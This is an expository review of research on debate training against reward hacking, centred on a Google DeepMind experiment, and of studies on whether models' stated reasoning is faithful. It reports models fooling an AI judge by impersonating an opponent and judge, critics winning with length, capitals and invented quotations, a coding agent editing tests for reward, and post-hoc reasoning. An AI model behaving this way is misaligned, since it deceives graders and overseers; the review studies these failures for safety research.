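*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, reports a larger experiment in which the judge remained much more reliable. Several of the researchers had worked on Kenton's 2024 study of prompted debates. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. They used half of the problems for training and half for testing.

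The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. Both could reason privately for as long as they liked, but the judge saw only what they chose to present, and Bob's visible critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of her reasoning. It voted eight times, and if a share *r* of the votes went to Alice,

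Alice's reward = *r*, Bob's reward = 1 − *r*

If Alice got six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, RLAIF without a critic, the same judge saw only Alice's solution. The team used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a separate RLVR run.

To track judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

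MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge approves, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves, and TN the wrong ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In this invented example, a judge assesses 70 right and 30 wrong solutions before and after a model learns to fool it.

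| | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 72% | 0.20 |

Accuracy is as high as 72% only because most of the solutions are right. The MCC shows that the verdicts have lost most of their ability to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution, a failure that the share of false approvals would not reveal.

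Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy rose at first, then declined. With Bob as the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training and stayed there.

| Training | Peak answer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

The team summarises this as the share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR that debate recovers:

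(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

### What Alice learned without an opponent

The baseline transcripts show how the judge failed. In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters during the day, putting each on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive while the secretary is working through the pile.

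Alice's solution also contained comments in the voices of an opponent and a judge, such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", although the baseline had no Bob. The judge repeated her argument and approved it. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

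A short critique could prevent this kind of approval. In a debate about the smallest possible value of an algebraic expression, Alice answered about 15.86, slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97. She had checked a condition that was necessary but not sufficient for a solution to exist. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that her value gave an equation with one real root when the problem required three, and the judge ruled against her.

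Learning to fool a judge also seems to generalise more easily than learning mathematics. Under RLVR, the model earned much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones, but with a model judge the gap was much smaller. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its problems also hurt RLVR's results more than the baseline's. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it uses on every problem.

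### How much the gain and the stability are worth

The gain of 2.1 points is small, and its statistical support is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached a higher peak than the baseline, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It is also based on only four debate runs and three baseline runs.

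The 45% is even less certain because RLVR had only one run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, the same 2.1-point gain would be about two-thirds of the gap.

The researchers consider stability more important than the higher peak, which is reasonable for the tasks debate is meant for. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its best point and lose only about two points compared with debate. Without an answer key, the developer sees the reward rising and can't tell that accuracy has started to fall. A method that stays near its peak is then much safer, even if the peak is no higher.

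However, the debate runs also trained more slowly. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in judge hacking may therefore come from smaller updates. Slower training cannot fully explain the delay, because Alice reached a higher accuracy in debate than in the baseline. But the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show when judge hacking would have begun in the baseline at the lower learning rate.

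The team also checked whether the players were still changing after accuracy levelled off, since two players could keep adapting to each other while their win rates stayed constant. It matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the team found no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

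### Why the critic needs a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate because their length swayed the judge. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects her right and wrong solutions alike, they all earn the same reward, so she has nothing to learn from.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, and accuracy was similar at all three settings. Bob still did not become an honest critic. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but because he earned nothing for agreeing, he rarely did so later. He behaved the same way when another prompt told him to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these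 seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

In its post, the team compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. On this view, Bob may lie without undermining the protocol, as long as Alice's first answer improves. The team admits that his bold type and capital letters fell short of this ideal. It also worries that a limit short enough to stop such tactics may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

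A separate test suggests that Bob had more trouble convincing the judge than recognising mistakes. The team kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to determine Bob's rewards. Bob learned to say whether Alice's solution was right reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

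Deciding the winner by the final answer alone may have made this harder. A flawed derivation can still end in the right number, so exposing a flawed step did not settle the debate. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

To see how much debate could make up for a poor judge, the team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. In the baseline, this judge was fooled even faster. Adding Bob's critique improved both the judge's MCC and answer accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by Alice improved them further. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

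The arguments got worse. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations of her own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read both sides. This is one of the few results where an extra turn clearly improved the outcome, but the benefit apparently did not depend on the players learning to argue honestly.

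The team then tested whether the rewards could overcome instructions to deceive. It told Alice to hide a mistake that would make her final answer wrong. At first she often complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake.

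Training without a critic also overcame the instruction, so this result partly reflects reinforcement learning in general. Debate again raised peak performance and kept the judge reliable for longer. In one version with the weakened judge, Bob also had instructions to bring about the wrong verdict, and he kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge performed worse, but Alice still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate.

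The researchers say that an instruction in a prompt is a mild test. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might be harder to change. Two such models could also collude, and the researchers concede in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They hope to start with models that do not yet collude and use debate to keep them from learning to.

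### Alternatives that did not help

The DeepMind team tried several other ways to make the judge harder to fool, but none beat the RLAIF baseline. In one, the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one, but the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and Alice learned to fool it faster than in the baseline.

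Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had better results with comparisons on a different task. They trained an auditor model to find hidden behaviours they had planted in other models. When the reward was a score for each investigation, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were harder to exploit. The failure of comparisons in the DeepMind experiment may therefore have been specific to that judge or to mathematics.

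The DeepMind team also had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps. With this change, her accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster than in the baseline, perhaps because the format distracted the model from the mathematics. The team did not report trying Zhou's method, in which the judge works out its own answer first.

Preliminary debates that allowed a draw or used an untrained critic did about as well as the baseline or worse. The researchers conclude that Bob, the critic, has to train together with Alice, the proposer. This fits the purpose of self-play, since a fixed critic cannot adapt to Alice's new tricks. In Arcadia Alignment's search experiments, an ordinary prompted critic was about as useful as a more strongly selected one. The two findings are compatible because search does not let the proposer develop new tricks over time.

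### Why the two experiments in mathematics differ

The DeepMind paper emphasises that debate reduced judge hacking, but hacking got worse in the project using MATH. Several differences between the two could explain the conflicting results.

| | Project using MATH | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
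| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to AIME |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No fixed limit |
| Visible critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, except in runs with a rebuttal |

The DeepMind team first cites the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems when allowed to reason at length, and the team thinks this is why the other researchers restricted its reasoning. Part of the rise in accuracy may then have come from Qwen learning to solve problems it could already solve, but with shorter reasoning. On the AIME-like problems, Gemini still had mathematics to learn, both as a solver and as a critic.

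The limits on critiques probably matter more for the judge. A 768-token critique can run to several hundred words, enough room for emphatic repetition. When the DeepMind experiment was run without its word limit, it also produced a critic that won by overwhelming the judge. The stronger judge may also have helped, since hacking was slower in the MATH project too when Qwen replaced Llama.

The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both projects, a critic with enough freedom learned to win unfairly, but answers kept improving on MATH and collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs. The MATH answers may have kept improving because the Llama judge still slightly favored right solutions over wrong ones, or because 100 steps were too few for a collapse. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

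### Use in released models

No laboratory appears to have reported using debate to train a model it released. The studies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and academic groups present debate training as research. Elasky and colleagues write that current training for work that is hard to check relies largely on labels from human experts and ratings from models.

In one online discussion, a participant argued that if debate really improved the feedback models get in training, people trying to make models more useful would notice and adopt it. A researcher working on debate thought this less likely, because the benefits depend on many small design decisions and experiments that train several players at once are expensive. The DeepMind results support the researcher's view, since debate failed there until the team limited Bob's critiques. Debate training also needed a more complicated program and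 more steps to reach its peak.

Demand for such a method may grow. The DeepMind team expects laboratories to use current models as judges when training the next generation, because people cannot quickly assess a task whose record is millions of tokens long. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment says laboratories are increasingly likely to train against protocols like debate. It worries that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

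The DeepMind team thinks debate would improve safety mainly by preventing mistaken rewards, and less by teaching honesty directly. Its example is a coding agent that earns a reward by changing the tests its program is supposed to pass. If this happens often enough, the agent may become generally willing to ignore what users intended. A critic that caught the change could prevent the reward. So far, the team has trained debaters only on mathematics with known answers. For tasks without known answers, it suggests measuring results against a stronger model's judgments, which would work only as long as the trained model has not learned to fool the stronger model as well.

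## Whether the reasoning a model states becomes more faithful

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, gets 1/4, and then writes that it divided both numbers by 16. A judge who checks the solution will find nothing wrong, because the answer is right and the written method is valid, even though the model didn't use it. Someone has to change the question to expose the mismatch. The fraction 17/74 can't be simplified, but crossing out the sevens gives 1/4 again, so a model that answers 1/4 there has probably misdescribed its method.

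Most tests of whether stated reasoning reflects what produced an answer change something and check whether the reasoning accounts for the effect. Some experimenters add a hint to the question. *RFEval* (2026) instead inserts a misleading passage into the model's reasoning and records which answer each later part of the output supports. If the later reasoning supports B but the model answers C, the reasoning does not explain the answer. Experimenters can also cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the missing text to reach it.

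Testing whether a source supports an explanation is simpler, because the tester can compare each statement with the source. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), models debate whether a document supports a given summary. This is a way to detect unfaithful text, not to make a model write more faithfully.

There is little direct evidence on whether debate makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. No published experiment appears to have given the same model a hint test before and after debate training. The closest measurements come from group discussion.

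### Refining explanations of fact-checks

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, made an early attempt to improve explanations through discussion. They used PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that a reader can check only by combining several pieces of evidence. One claim is that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about the US government, but the evidence credits the list to someone named Fritz Edmunds.

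The researchers defined nine types of error. An explanation can distort a name, an event or a descriptive phrase from the evidence ("Fritz Foxworthy was credited"), or add one that the evidence does not contain ("Elon Musk was credited"), which gives six types. The other three are incoherent reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence. The procedure then works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes an explanation.
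2. Two debaters look for errors in it, one with the list of error types and one without.
3. Each debater reads the other's feedback and revises its own.
4. A judge model ends the exchange when the debaters agree, or it stops after a fixed number of rounds.
5. Another model rewrites the explanation using both sets of feedback.

Neither debater defends the explanation, so this is closer to group discussion than to debate. Human annotators checked 20 explanations from each method, and GPT-4 Turbo scored explanations for the full test set out of 5.

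| Method | Faithful, according to people | Errors found by people | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation written directly | 4 of 20 | 25 | 4.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 1 of 20 | 42 | 4.91 |
| One model revising its own explanation | 4 of 20 | 32 | 4.86 |
| Discussion, then revision | 6 of 20 | 17 | 4.99 |

Discussion produced the fewest errors, but its advantage of two faithful explanations out of 20 could easily be chance. The automatic scores add little support. The table shows the version of the score that agreed best with the human annotators, and its correlation with their judgements was only 0.15. This version's scores were nearly perfect for methods whose explanations people mostly rejected.

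### Does discussion lose the evidence?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) argues that discussion usually preserves the accuracy of answers but weakens their connection to the evidence. Shin measures this connection with the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS). GPT-4o splits a response into single claims, and other models compare each claim with the evidence. A claim's score is its similarity, from 0 to 1, to the closest passage that entails it, or 0 if no passage does. The SFS is the average of these scores. If two of four claims have support, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the response scores (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.35.

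The score therefore measures support from a source. It can't show whether the reasoning produced the answer.

Shin compared 16 procedures, using GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims from a dataset called SciFact. These are some of the results:

| Procedure | Accuracy | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no discussion | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Self-questioning without new evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| SocraSynth, a five-round debate | 48.1% | 0.213 |
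| Debate with retrieved evidence | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| DebateCV, another debate method | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Discussion with a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Shin's method, which rechecks the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

The single answer had the highest accuracy and SFS of all 16. DebateCV is Shin's main example of preserved accuracy, but its accuracy fell by seven points.

Shin explains the lower scores with a theorem. Let *E* be the evidence and *Oₜ* everything the agents write in round *t*. The mutual information *I*(*E*; *Oₜ*) measures how much that text reveals about the evidence. If the agents see the evidence only at the start, and each round depends only on the text of the previous one, then

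*I*(*E*; *Oₜ*₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *Oₜ*)

When people pass a message along a line and each hears only the person before them, nobody can recover a detail that the previous person left out. This follows from a standard result, the data processing inequality. Shin also claims that some information about the evidence must be lost whenever a debate round turns different texts into the same output. That is wrong, since a round could remove greetings from the texts without losing anything about the evidence.

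The assumptions also exclude many protocols. Shin accepts that the theorem does not cover group discussions in which the agents see the question again every round, along with any evidence it contains. It also does not cover judged debates in which the debaters keep consulting and quoting a text.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not limit the SFS. Suppose a response contains one supported claim and three invented ones. If the next round deletes the invented claims, the SFS quadruples, although the text contains no more information about the evidence. Shin acknowledges that the SFS does not estimate mutual information, but treats the decline in SFS as confirmation of the theorem.

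The measurements instead suggest that asking the model to argue lowered the score more than passing text between agents did. In SocraSynth, the score was already down to 0.156 in the first round, before the agents exchanged any arguments, and fell only to 0.125 by the fourth. Self-questioning kept a score of 0.308 without receiving new evidence, so the lack of new evidence can't explain most of the loss in SocraSynth. Majority voting scored near zero because its final output was a verdict of about 30 characters, with no reasoning to score.

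On a second dataset, of claims about Wikipedia articles, the drop from a single answer to SocraSynth was only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. Shin also planned to compare the SFS with human ratings but gave up because the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance. All three gave the same rating to only 4.5% of 200 responses. The experiment is some evidence that arguments contain fewer well-supported claims than direct answers do, but it does not show that this is true of debate in general.

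### Answers that change before the reasoning starts

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the reasoning agents write in a discussion produces their answers. Three copies of a model answered multiple-choice questions and then discussed them for three rounds. Whenever an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point where it had read the other agents' messages but not yet written anything, and made it answer immediately. In a control condition, agents reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing anyone else's.

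| Model | Changed answers already fixed, discussion | Changed answers already fixed, control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer, it could already give the new answer before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Putting neutral text where the reasoning would go made little difference for Qwen, but inserting Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the difference between discussion and control from 43 points to under five. This suggests that the early answer was not completely settled, and the agent's own reasoning may still have helped maintain it.

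Reasoning written after a decision can still describe it accurately. Batra and colleagues showed agents either just the answer of a peer who disagreed or the peer's reasoning without the final line. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. If an argument persuades an agent and the agent then repeats it, the agent may be explaining fairly well why it changed its answer. But a peer's reasoning usually reveals the peer's answer even without the last line, so the test can't fully separate persuasion from copying.

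Some influences are less likely to appear in the stated reasoning. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, with the wording unchanged, multiplied the odds in favour of the text's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Like the professor in the hint test, the label changes the answer without adding any argument, so an agent that explains only the argument leaves out the label's influence.

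When agents agree, a reader can mistake their explanations for independent support, though the explanations may all reflect one decision. Batra and colleagues estimate that, on questions where three agents initially disagreed, the agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

An agent may also change its answer just because someone asks again. To separate these cases, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) has each agent answer again under three conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their full reasoning. It attributes a change to conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reflecting alone. After contact with peers, some agents switched to an answer that no peer had given, so they were not copying.

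Agents' comments on each other's arguments can be just as poor a guide to their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of friendly replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet the models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. This mismatch isn't necessarily unfaithful, since someone can accept an objection without changing their overall view. In one test, Qwen kept its chosen option after criticism but usually endorsed its earlier statement less strongly.

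These experiments do not settle whether judged debate makes stated reasoning more faithful, because no judge rewarded the agents for exposing bad reasoning. Batra's test also covered only small models and left out questions with numerical answers, where writing out the steps probably matters more.

### Making the arguments determine the verdict

Another approach is to calculate the answer from the arguments, so that they can't be an afterthought. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, have a model write arguments for and against a claim. A judge model rates each argument and also picks the more persuasive one from each opposing pair. A formula combines these judgements into a strength for each argument, and another turns the strengths into a verdict. With one argument on each side, strengths *s* for support and *a* for attack, and a starting score *τ* for the claim, it gives

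score = *τ* + (*s* − *a*)(1 − *τ*) if *s* ≥ *a*

score = *τ* − (*a* − *s*)*τ* if *a* > *s*

The system accepts the claim if the score is above 0.5. If *τ* = 0.5, *s* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.4, the score is 0.7. A user who thinks the judge underrated the objection can raise *a* to 0.9, which lowers the score to 0.45 and reverses the verdict.

Wadhwa and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the verdict follows from the strengths by a fixed rule. They do not measure faithfulness, and the rule guarantees only the step from strengths to verdict. A user can see that the supporting argument got 0.8 but not why. If the judge gave it a high score for its length or technical vocabulary, the verdict depends on something the explanation doesn't mention.

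ART also lowers accuracy when the underlying model is strong. Llama 3.3 70B was right 76.0%, 81.0% and 81.6% of the time on three sets of claims when it answered directly, but 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4% with ART. Smaller models often did better with ART than alone, but the 70B model judged their arguments, and its direct answers were more accurate than any ART result on the same set.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

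A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI developed a version in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) after finding that training only for correctness made solutions harder to check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it became very accurate, but its solutions got longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

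In the game, a small verifier first learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then trains in two roles. It is rewarded in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

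Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people could check its work about as well as the original model's. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people seemed to find them harder to spot, although that part of the study had design flaws. The game resembles consultancy more than debate because the verifier sees one solution at a time, and it requires problems with known answers.

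*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form a verifier can check. The reader then checks a text the solver did not write. Even a translation that matches the solver's solution doesn't show how the solver found it.

A solution can therefore be easy to check without being a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility does not take into account how the prover reasoned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser who asks a model for a schedule without conflicts. The organiser can check the schedule against the records of speakers and rooms, and this check is valid even if the model's account of how it built the schedule is false. Conversely, an explanation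 such as "this looked like other problems I have seen" might be faithful but give a judge nothing to check.

When a supervisor is deciding whether to accept a single answer, being able to check it matters more than whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful. Faithfulness matters when the supervisor wants to predict what the model will do next. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method also gives 1/4 for 17/74, which is wrong. The supervisor could predict that error from a faithful account of the method, but not from checking the first answer.

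### What a reward for the final answer leaves out

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model the same reward for simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 whether or not its method is valid. Debates that reward only the final answer, like those in Google DeepMind's training experiment, have the same problem. If a proposer openly crosses out the sixes, critics have little reason to object, and the proposer has little reason to stop.

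Marking each step would help with that proposer, but it wouldn't catch one that crosses out the sixes and claims to have divided by 16, because every written step is valid. Catching this requires experimenting on the model as well as reading its solution closely. For example, a critic could give 17/74 to a fresh copy of the proposer and show the judge the result. Cross-examination in OpenAI's physics debates was similar, but it was meant to clarify ambiguous claims. No debate training experiment appears to have rewarded critics for testing whether a proposer's stated reasoning produced its answer.
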